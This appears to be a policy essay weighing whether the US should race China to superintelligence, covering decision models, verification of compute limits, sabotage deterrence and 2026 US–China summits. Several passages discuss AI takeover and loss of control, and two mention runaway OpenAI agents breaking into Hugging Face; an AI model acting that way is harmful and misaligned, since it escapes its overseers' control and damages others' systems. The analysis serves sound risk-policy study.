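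China's failure to see what AI can do may be a better reason to race than Katzke and Futerman allow. An American planner could believe that China is not trying to build superintelligence now but will once it sees what AI can do, and so want to finish first. The public evidence on the Chinese government's aims in late 2026 roughly fits this view. But the plan works only if China stays unconcerned until the United States finishes, and American officials make that less likely when they keep announcing that whoever wins the AI race will win overall.

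Katzke and Futerman argue that if AI is decisive, loss of control would be both worse and more likely, though they take no position on how likely it is overall. It would be worse because nobody could stop a system that can defeat every army. It would be more likely because, in their view, a lead would be decisive only if AI improved extremely fast, which would leave researchers very little time to check whether methods that controlled one system still worked on a much stronger one.

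A superintelligence that obeyed its owners could still endanger the country that built it. If it could defeat China's armed forces, the few people in charge of it could also use it to defeat anyone at home who tried to remove them. The shorter version of the argument, in AI Frontiers, raises the problem of how courts could enforce a ruling against an agency with such a system. A race would increase this danger, because the government would develop the system quickly and in secret, before Congress or the public could set rules for its use.

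People like Bessent, who think that nothing else would matter if China won, cannot easily dismiss this argument, because they have already accepted that AI will be extraordinarily powerful. But Katzke and Futerman show only that racing is dangerous, not that one country would be safer if it held back alone. One of their own examples suggests that it might not be. Suppose the US thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the US doesn't, which it considers just as bad. A government that cares only about its own survival would build it. Their case for restraint therefore depends on both countries being able to hold back together.

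### What racing does to safety

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing increases several largely separate dangers. AI with the wrong goals could take over, or a small group could use obedient AI to seize power. A frightened rival could start a war. Rapid change could disrupt one part of society after another until institutions collapsed. Competition could push people to hand more decisions to AI until they no longer controlled anything important. Better alignment would help mainly with AI that has the wrong goals. The other dangers require laws, treaties and new institutions, which take time to set up.

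Racing also leaves less time for alignment research. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study the models at each level of ability before stronger ones replace them. Tests for dangerous behaviour also become much less useful, because a developer that finds its model is unsafe may keep going for fear of falling behind.

Some advocates of racing reply that alignment research needs better models, both to study and to use as researchers. Amodei made a similar objection to a pause in 2023. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that frontier models can help, but they expect developers in a race to put most of their people and computers into making AI more capable. They cite a report that OpenAI broke a promise to give its alignment team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured. OpenAI disbanded that team in 2024.

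Other evidence suggests that competition weakens safety work. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, points out in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies in 2025 that let them relax their safeguards if others did. Outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage accepts that better procedures explain part of the change. These companies were competing mainly with each other, so a national race with China would add to the existing pressure.

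### Whether racing would produce a usable lead

The US might take all these risks and still not gain a usable lead. A small lead may not be decisive, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a rival has several ways to stay close. One is to steal the leading model. Experts generally put AI companies at level two or three on a common five-level scale of computer security, whose top level can withstand a determined attack by a well-resourced state. A rival that could not steal the model might sabotage the project or attack its data centres.

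An intelligence explosion could give a country a large lead before a rival had time to respond. But it would also make loss of control more likely, and a country whose AI no longer obeyed it would not have a lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that a decisive advantage is still possible, but less certain than those racing for it suppose.

Rendall and colleagues warn of three risks in a race: the US could lose it, it could cause a war, or humans could lose control of AI. Americans who favour racing pay the least attention to the risk of losing. China has far less computing power than the US and, as far as is publicly known, no national project to build superintelligence. If American talk of a race persuaded China to start such a project, the US would face a much stronger competitor. Aschenbrenner, who wants the US to race, writes in *Situational Awareness* that over a decade China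 added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and he thinks China could outbuild the US on the largest data centres.

A race could lead to war even if neither government planned one. Rendall and colleagues give the example of a secret cyberattack that compromises one side's weapons. Because that side wouldn't know, both could enter a confrontation expecting to win. They also worry about loss of control, where the least careful developer may decide the outcome for everyone. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50 percent or higher. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 makes the worry about loss of control less speculative, though the agents involved were far from superintelligent.

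Whether these arguments defeat the case for racing depends partly on what China would do if the US held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether the US should race if China were certain to race regardless. They think nobody can be certain of that, and that American restraint would make a Chinese race less likely. This is a reasonable view of the Chinese government, but it is less convincing for companies such as Zhipu, which have commercial reasons to build self-improving AI whatever the US does.

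### Aschenbrenner's healthy lead

Aschenbrenner shares many of these fears, and they are among his reasons for wanting the US to be far ahead. He argues that a country with a two-month lead would have to rush through an intelligence explosion, while one with a two-year lead could use part of that time for safety. At a critical moment, it might delay for six months, or move much of its computing power from making AI more capable to making it safe. Once it was clear that the US would win, he would have the US offer China a deal. The US would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology.

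This is the most sensible version of the case for racing, because it gives the lead a purpose beyond winning. It also resembles Amodei's plan to slow down only as much as the lead allows. But the American lead in late 2026 is probably three to nine months, so a six-month delay would use up most or all of it. Better security and tighter chip controls could lengthen the lead without speeding up AI development.

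The US would also have to stop at the right moment. A president who has spent years saying that every month counts may find it hard to pause for six months, particularly if the warning signs are ambiguous. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would want to stop, since they think it has shown little concern about alignment. That is a little harsh, because the AI Action Plan did call for research into how models work, but Trump has repeatedly treated the US lead as a reason not to slow down.

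A long lead would leave time for safety work that a close race wouldn't, but it would also give the losing side a reason to attack. If the US were two years ahead, China could see its defeat coming well in advance. Aschenbrenner recognises this, and his proposed deal is partly an attempt to head off "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage American projects. But China would have to trust a promise of non-interference that the US could soon break without fear of punishment.

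### Kreps's case for speed

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues, in her collection with colleagues, that a slow approach to AGI may be more dangerous than a fast one. She thinks the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives, while governments are unsure what their rivals have built and how they mean to use it, and that reaching AGI sooner would leave less time for mistakes. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's forces and intentions and had repeated crises, including those over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

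AGI might then make mistakes less common. Kreps imagines governments using it to simulate a crisis before they act. A system might estimate, for instance, how a rival would interpret a blockade, or how much sanctions would hurt the economy of the country imposing them. If rivals used similar simulations, they might at least agree on the likely results of a move.

Her argument assumes that governments can tell roughly how capable their rivals' systems are, for example from published tests and the computing power in use, and that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. But a race would give developers more reason to hide their progress, and Kreps acknowledges that a state that was open about its AI could lose out to one that wasn't. Her timetable also looks much too long in late 2026, when many forecasters expect AI to match the best human AI researchers within a year or two. If they are right, the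 uncertain period will be short anyway, and racing might shorten it by only a few months.

The Cold War also suggests that openness matters more than speed. The missile gap scare ended after American satellites photographed the Soviet Union, and building American missiles faster would not have ended it. Reaching AGI might start a new period of uncertainty about who was close to superintelligence. But Kreps identifies a real problem with restraint. If neither side could check what the other was doing during a long pause, both might spend years suspecting the other of running a secret project.

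### Could domination be permanent?

People who would accept great risks to stop China from winning often believe that nobody could ever undo its victory. Past dictatorships have ended in coups, revolts, defeats and succession struggles. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could remove nearly all of these threats. It could replace soldiers and police who might refuse orders, and use near-perfect lie detection to check every citizen for signs of dissent. Rendall and colleagues, who reject his conclusion, call this a reasonable fear.

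Permanent global tyranny might be almost as bad as human extinction, and some people would consider it worse. But it would require much more than a Chinese lead in AI. The lead would have to be decisive against nuclear powers. China's rulers would have to want to govern other countries, and there is little evidence that they do. They would also have to keep control of systems far more intelligent than themselves for as long as their rule lasted.

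An American monopoly on superintelligence could become permanent in the same way. A country with elections and independent courts would plausibly be less likely to abuse it, but those institutions have never had to restrain anyone with an army that always obeys. The prospect of permanent rule is therefore a reason to fear any such monopoly, though perhaps a Chinese one more than an American one.

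### A decision example

A simple calculation shows how these disagreements fit together. All the probabilities are invented.

Suppose that if the US races, China has a 10 percent chance of taking the lead and humans have a 15 percent chance of losing control of AI. If the US holds back, the first chance rises to 25 percent and the second falls to 8 percent. Let q be the chance that a lead proves decisive, D the harm from Chinese domination, and A the harm from losing control of AI.

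- Expected loss from racing: 0.10 × q × D + 0.15 × A
- Expected loss from restraint: 0.25 × q × D + 0.08 × A

Racing is better only if 0.15 × q × D is greater than 0.07 × A, where q is the probability that a lead is decisive, D is how bad domination would be, and A is how bad losing control would be. If a lead is certain to be decisive (q = 1), racing is better when domination is more than about 0.47 times as bad as losing control. If q is 0.3, domination must be more than about 1.56 times as bad. For someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad, racing is better only if q is above about 47 percent.

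People disagree about how D compares with A because they value different things. Arthur Compton, a physicist who had feared German atomic bombs in 1942, later discussed the worry that the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman quote him as saying that slavery under the Nazis would be better than risking "the final curtain on mankind". For Compton, A was far larger than D. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expresses the opposite view. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, fear that officials who reason this way could accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

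The value of q is a hard factual question. A lead of a few months with systems like today's is unlikely to be decisive against the United States. If q were 0.1, racing would be better only if domination were nearly five times as bad as losing control. Just before a very fast intelligence explosion, q could be much higher.

People also disagree about what restraint would achieve. The table shows how large D must be for racing to be better when one part of the example changes at a time.

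| Assumption | If q = 1 | If q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.47 A | 1.56 A |
| China is careless, so American restraint cuts the chance of loss of control only to 13% | 0.13 A | 0.44 A |
| A short slowdown raises China's chance of leading only to 13% and cuts loss of control only to 12% | 1.00 A | 3.33 A |
| Racing also adds a 2% chance of a war half as bad as losing control | 0.53 A | 1.78 A |
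| Both chances of losing control are twice as high (30% and 16%) | 0.93 A | 3.11 A |

The argument for racing is strongest if Chinese developers take no precautions. An uncontrolled Chinese system would threaten Americans too, so American caution may then reduce the danger only a little. Restraint is easiest to defend when the slowdown is short, because the United States would give up little of its lead. Someone can therefore consistently oppose a long halt by one country and favour several months of extra testing.

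The last row illustrates the main idea of "The Manhattan Trap", that AI powerful enough to make a lead decisive would probably also be harder to control. People who favor racing tend to assume a higher q without also assuming a higher risk of losing control. If both chances of losing control double, so does the value of D needed to justify racing.

The calculation leaves out the medicines and economic growth that faster AI might bring, and the harm that a Chinese lead could do to Taiwan without being decisive against the United States. It also leaves out the danger of tyranny at home. If an American lead had a 20 percent chance of ending in a dictatorship as bad as Chinese domination, winning would be worth a fifth less, and the original threshold at q = 1 would rise from 0.47 A to 0.58 A. The calculation doesn't include China's response either, and American restraint might lead China to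 slow down too.

The US also has options besides racing and slowing down. Sharing alignment research with China would lower the risk of losing control of AI without giving up much of the lead, and Rendall and colleagues argue that every state has an interest in spreading such research. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the US AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, whatever course the technology takes.

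### Preventive attack

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Against an AI project, it could include missile strikes on data centres, hacking, sabotage and the murder of researchers. A government that expects to be helpless in two years may prefer a dangerous fight now. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller mentions Japan's decision in 1941 to start a disastrous war out of strategic desperation.

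Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes a RAND finding that preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Clark sees a dilemma for government advisers, because keeping leaders ignorant of what AI may soon do seems crazy, but informing them could make them more willing to attack. Mueller advises a country that is ahead not to oversell AGI's military potential to an insecure rival, as Bessent does when he claims that nothing else would matter if China pulled away.

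In an earlier RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and concluded that preventive war is unlikely. But they thought a state was relatively more likely to start such a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly. That is plausible, because a state that already had AGI would know its value, which a state watching a rival's unfinished project could only guess. If so, the danger of war might continue after a state wins the race.

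Nuclear weapons are the main reason to expect that states won't attack a rival's AI program. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the US or China going to war with a nuclear power to stop what looks like harmless research, especially while many leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction. An attack might also fail, because American AI is spread across many companies and sites. Mueller suggests that China might not want to stop American progress. It could follow close behind, steal what American researchers discover and use it more effectively than the US does.

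These reasons would matter less in an emergency. The US accepted a real risk of nuclear war in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. Smaller attacks are always harder to deter. A hacker or saboteur might hope to avoid detection, whereas nobody could bomb American data centres anonymously. A state that was losing the race also might not mind retaliation against its own AI industry, which Mueller compares to trading a rook for a queen in chess. But attacks that are easy to hide would probably do less damage, so a desperate government might be tempted to go further.

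Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to use the threat of sabotage to create stability, an approach they call mutual assured AI malfunction. If every major power expected its rivals to disable any attempt to build superintelligence, none would try. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such threats might buy time, but they worry that once security improves enough to keep out hackers and saboteurs, only missiles will be left. A government might then fire them at a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a dangerous model there. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

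### Taiwan's chips

Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, including most of those that Nvidia sells to American AI companies. Aschenbrenner compares this to having most of the world's uranium in Berlin in 1960, when that was the city the United States and the Soviet Union were most likely to fight over.

China could slow American AI by blockading Taiwan or destroying its chip plants, without attacking American territory. Export controls give it more reason to do so, because they leave China with less to lose than the US if production stopped. A Chinese leader who already wanted the island might see an AI race as a reason not to wait. The US would have another reason to defend Taiwan. Mueller adds that in a war over the island, either side might attack the other's AI industry even if AI had not caused the war.

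China wants to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027, which is unfortunately around when many forecasters expect AI to take over much of AI research.

However, an attack on Taiwan would be a slow way to stop an American AI project. American companies would keep the chips they had already installed, so a project a few months from superintelligence could probably continue. An attack would do more harm to a project that still needed several years of new chips, but at that stage Chinese leaders would have less reason to panic. A war would also cut off the many ordinary chips that Chinese industry buys from Taiwan. Fear of American AI is therefore unlikely to cause an invasion by itself. Rendall and colleagues make the more plausible claim that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

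## Whether restraint can be agreed and verified with a rival

People who hold premise 5, that no agreement would bind China, usually have one of two worries. China may want to race no matter what the US does, in which case it would break any promise. Or China may prefer to hold back, but neither country could tell whether the other was cheating. Inspections would help against cheating, but they can't make a government want an agreement.

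### Two games

Game theorists model these two worries as a prisoner's dilemma and a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only because it fears the other will cheat.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, presents a model that can produce either game. Two countries simultaneously choose between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety. One of them is certain to reach AGI first. The winner gets a benefit A, and the loser gets a smaller benefit B from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance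 drops to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the risks of misuse, war and loss of control.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that A is 10, B is 2 and a country that holds back alone has a 25 percent chance of winning. If both hold back, each has an expected score of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. A country that races alone has an expected score of 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 − c, or 8 − c. The two tables show one country's expected score, and the rival faces the same choice.

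A prisoner's dilemma (c = 1):

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This country holds back | 6 | 3 |
| This country races | 7 | 5 |

A trust dilemma (c = 3):

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This country holds back | 6 | 1 |
| This country races | 5 | 3 |

When c is 1, racing is better in both columns, so both countries race and end up with 5 instead of 6. If c rises to 3 and nothing else changes, a country that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too.

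Before the cost c is subtracted, a country gains (0.5 − x) × (A − B) by racing alone, which is 2 in this example. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is smaller than that gain and a trust dilemma if c is larger. A government should hold back if the probability that its rival will hold back is greater than the gain divided by c. With a gain of 2, that probability must be more than two-thirds if the cost is 3, but only more than 10 percent if the cost is 20. In a prisoner's dilemma the ratio is above one, so a government should not hold back even if it is certain that its rival will.

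### Which game the US and China are in

Abraham and colleagues conclude that the game depends on what the two governments believe, and that both will keep accelerating as long as they think the benefit of being first outweighs the danger. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. In their example, a government scores 10 if both cooperate, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. It then needs to be only about 11 percent sure that its rival will cooperate for cooperation to be the better choice. But the scores are illustrative, and they assume that peace is far better than a race.

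The disagreement is about how the danger of racing changes with the size of the prize. If AI is decisive, losing is a disaster rather than a smaller benefit. Changing B from 2 to −90 raises the gain from racing alone from 2 to 25, so the shared cost, c, would have to exceed 25 to keep the game a trust dilemma. Believing premise 1 therefore makes premise 5 more plausible. Katzke and Futerman answer that AI powerful enough to make losing so terrible would also make war and loss of control much more likely, so c would rise too. Someone who thinks, like Bessent, that nothing else would matter if China won, and who also sees little danger in racing, would see the game as a prisoner's dilemma.

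Both governments also have to believe in the danger. The RAND model assumes that they have identical beliefs. If only Washington thought c was large, Beijing would race regardless, and Washington, expecting this, would race too. Articles about loss of control in the Communist Party's journals therefore matter even when they announce no policy. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, similarly found that accumulating risks could create conditions for cooperation.

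In the model, the harm from racing, c, is the same whether one country races or both do, so a country gains no safety by holding back alone. This assumption may make restraint look worse than it is, because two reckless projects are probably more dangerous than one. If c were 3 with one country racing and 6 with both, a country facing a racing rival would get a payoff of 1 by holding back and 0 by joining in, so it would hold back even without an agreement.

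Abraham and colleagues also let the game run for many rounds, with some chance of AGI arriving in each. The two countries can then cooperate, even in a prisoner's dilemma, if each threatens to race from then on should the other accelerate. But the threat works only if they can detect cheating and if AGI is far enough away for the punishment to hurt. Recent forecasts suggest AGI may not be that far away.

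### What inspectors could check

Most verification proposals focus on computing power, because it is the most visible thing a frontier model requires. As of late 2026, nobody has tried any of them on a national scale, but the basic methods are fairly well understood.

Verification could start with chips, because a handful of plants make nearly all advanced AI chips and only a few companies make the high-bandwidth memory that goes into them. Inspectors could register every new chip at the factory and later check that it was where its owner said it was. Chips already in use are harder to count, because companies have bought millions of them and smugglers have taken some to China.

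Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much power. An H100 chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, uses about 1.4 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them use about 140 megawatts, as much as roughly 100,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the substations and cooling units, and Epoch AI used such images to estimate the size of the Horinger site.

An inspector can know that a data centre exists without knowing what its chips are doing. A developer could declare each large training run in advance, with the number of chips and the dates. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check such declarations. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it was training. Inspectors would later pick chips at random and compare the fingerprints with the developer's records. If 5 percent of the chips had been secretly used for something else,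 a random sample of 100 would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only 1 percent had, the chance would be 63 percent. The method depends on chips that neither the owner nor the inspector can tamper with. Engineers would have to design these chips, and both governments would have to trust them.

Inspectors on site could also check the cables that connect the chips. Chips that train a large model together exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer customers' questions can work in small groups. An agreement could limit the connections between groups, so that a data centre could still run chatbots but would be poor at large training runs. Rivals have accepted such intrusive inspections before. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years watching the gates of a Soviet missile plant, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant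 in Utah.

Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance often reveal enough to threaten a country's security. For example, inspections that show a rival where a country keeps its AI chips also show it where to strike.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think this puts AI in a "dead zone" where traditional arms control is ruled out. Civilian and military AI are often the same software, and both are integrated into the economy, so inspectors would need access to both commercial and military secrets. They propose instead an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for example with distinct hardware or watermarks. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion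 from large markets. The cartel could ease a security dilemma, but it would do little about a dangerous model a company had built for ordinary customers.

Katzke and Futerman use earlier work by Vaynman and Volpe to reach a more hopeful conclusion about superintelligence. A project to build it would need the very largest data centres, and no economy would depend on it yet. They suggest separating the computers that train such a system from those that run military AI, so that inspectors could visit the training computers without seeing the military ones.

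That separation was easier to imagine in 2024. The companies closest to superintelligence now sell their models to hundreds of millions of people, and the American military used Claude in its targeting system against Iran. An agreement covering all AI looks unworkable, but a limit on the few largest training runs is much more promising, because inspectors would have to visit dozens of sites instead of every office with a server.

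### What would escape detection

Better algorithms are the biggest gap, because they let a smaller site do the work of a larger one.

Suppose a frontier model takes 500,000 chips three months to train. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need more than 12 years to train the same model. The site would use about 14 megawatts, so it could pass for a factory. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. At that rate, the hidden site could match the model's performance in 19 months of training if it started two years later, and in a little over two months if it started four years later. With AI now doing much of the research, the efficiency gains may come faster. A limit on computing power would therefore have to tighten over time, or the agreement would have to expire.

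Other violations would be hard to detect even at large sites. Thousands of copies of an existing model working as AI researchers might look much like thousands of copies answering customers. A developer could also split training between several small data centres, or rent chips in a country that hadn't signed the agreement.

Not every violation would matter, though. Suppose both countries halt frontier development but China secretly continues at a fraction of its normal speed. The time China would need to catch up is the American lead divided by that fraction.

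| Speed of the secret project | 8-month US lead | 3-month US lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of normal | 80 months | 30 months |
| 25% of normal | 32 months | 12 months |
| 50% of normal | 16 months | 6 months |

If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, which is only a guess, a secret Chinese project would need a quarter of the country's AI chips to run at half the normal speed, and 1 percent to run at a tenth. Inspectors would probably miss 1 percent, but a project of that size would need years to close even a three-month gap. Inspectors would have a much better chance of noticing that a quarter of the chips were missing. Once they did, the US could start training again on the chips it already had, so China would have ended the agreement for a gain of a few months.

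The calculation is too reassuring if the halt comes just below the threshold of an intelligence explosion, because a small secret advance might then be enough to trigger one. It also assumes that China doesn't steal the best American model and that inspectors are allowed in. The Soviet Union continued its biological weapons programme for nearly two decades under a treaty that banned it but had no inspections.

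China would have a similar worry. If the US has nine times as many chips, 1 percent of the American stock equals 9 percent of China's. The US is also already ahead, so any secret progress would add to its lead. China might reasonably ask for stricter inspections than the US does.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Mutual assured AI malfunction, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose in *Superintelligence Strategy*, requires no trust, because each side holds back for fear of sabotage by the other. The sabotage could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run and end with missile attacks on data centres. To keep it from escalating, they want governments to make the order of these steps clear in advance and to build large data centres far from cities.

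An AI project is easier to disrupt than a nuclear arsenal. A saboteur needs only to cause delay, and spoiling a training run doesn't kill anyone. The threat of sabotage might also persuade a reluctant government to accept inspections as the less unpleasant option.

But the delay may be short. Stuxnet wrecked perhaps a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. An AI developer can keep backup copies of its model at several sites and resume from the latest one. To hold a project back for years, a saboteur would have to succeed repeatedly against people who had learned from each attack.

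It's also unclear what would trigger an attack. A nuclear strike is obvious to everyone, but progress towards superintelligence has no such moment, and it may consist largely of AI systems doing research inside an ordinary company. Governments would need to know what their rivals were training, and a wrong guess could start a war. Verifying a treaty would require the same information, so a government that relied on sabotage instead could do without trust but would still need verification.

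The proposal also conflicts with computer security. It is stable only while each side's projects remain vulnerable to sabotage, but the US has good reasons to protect its models from theft, and protections that stop thieves also stop many saboteurs.

### Riding out the race

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller divides the ways of averting attacks on AI projects into protection, threats of punishment, and reassurance. AGI Rideout, the strategy Frelinger and Mueller published with RAND in April 2026, relies mainly on protection. They think that an all-out race, driven by the belief that whoever gets AGI first will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage, is itself a serious danger to the US. Under their strategy, the US would try to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and keep its options open for afterwards, rather than try to win the race or slow it down.

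Some proposals draw on the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. Missile submarines, for example, made a surprise attack pointless without requiring either side to disarm. Similarly, an AI industry spread over many sites, with spare chips and electrical transformers in storage, would be a less tempting target. This is nearly the opposite of what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend, because their strategy depends on rivals being able to sabotage each other's AI projects, and a resilient project is harder to sabotage.

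Rideout's great advantage is that the US could do it alone, so it would still be useful if premise 5 were true. It might even make an agreement easier. In RAND's model of the race, a country that could survive coming second would have less to lose, which would shrink the gap between A and B and move the game towards a trust dilemma. But stronger networks and better defences would offer only limited protection if a Chinese or American company lost control of a superintelligence. Preparing to counter AI-enabled weapons could also look threatening to Beijing, especially if the preparations included American weapons.

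### What the two governments have agreed

Washington and Beijing have talked about AI at three summits in 2026. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

The September summit in Washington produced the firmest commitments. China's written record, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, a communication channel for AI incidents, and a memorandum on crisis communication that the two armed forces will conclude as soon as possible. The next exchange in the dialogue is due in November. The White House announced the same dialogue as the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue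 amid AI tensions*, 2026). It also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), although the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

An incident channel could be valuable. If runaway agents from a Chinese company broke into American hospitals, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a prompt call from Beijing might persuade Washington that the break-in wasn't a deliberate attack. But neither the channel nor the dialogue limits what anyone may build.

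The results of the third summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, are less clear. Trump said the two sides had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in a December column. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) notes that the US had tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China just before the meeting. The Chinese record, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention guardrails. It reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate more about AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

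The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved" in military decisions made with AI (The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026)). Voice of America reported that this agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how it would work.

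A promise to keep humans involved would be hard to enforce even if it were written down. "Involved" could describe a soldier who picks a target and lets the drone steer itself, or an officer who approves a list of a thousand targets without reading it. An army could also remove the human with a software update that no inspector would see. The promise is still worth having for nuclear weapons, because neither the US nor China wants to start a nuclear war by mistake. Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

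So by late 2026 the two countries have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but not to restraint. This is weak evidence for premise 5, because neither government has formally proposed a limit that the other refused.

### Proposals for shared limits

The heads of the leading American companies have gone further than their government. The last step of Amodei's September plan is for democracies to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously. He thinks the outside evaluators Anthropic has invited in are the key to checking any promise to slow down. That could work between American companies, but an agreement with China would require evaluators to have the same access at DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the US to believe their reports. Chinese officials would presumably be as reluctant to admit Americans as Anthropic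 would be to admit inspectors chosen by Beijing.

In his November essay, Amodei welcomes the incident channel and calls for more coordination with China on safety, "while also holding the line on export controls". These aims partly conflict. Export controls give the US something to bargain with and would slow a Chinese violation, but they also reinforce the suspicion in Beijing that American talk of safety is a way to keep China behind.

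On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported that the limits would rise over time, and that a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The agreement would address the fear of a Chinese lead only if Chinese companies joined, which would probably require Beijing's approval.

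One proposal is to measure ability by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to guessing among ten equally likely words each time, and lower is better. An inspector could measure this in an afternoon with some unpublished text, without counting chips, but the developer would have to hand over its best model and not a weaker one. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks and can make it far more capable without improving its predictions of text.

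China would have more reason to agree to a ceiling of this kind than to a freeze. If both countries stopped where they are, the US would stay several months ahead for as long as the agreement lasted, which is what Xin Qiang of Fudan University meant by locking in a lead. Under a common ceiling, American companies would reach the limit first and wait while Chinese companies caught up, but an American president who wants to stay ahead would have to accept parity for as long as the ceiling held.
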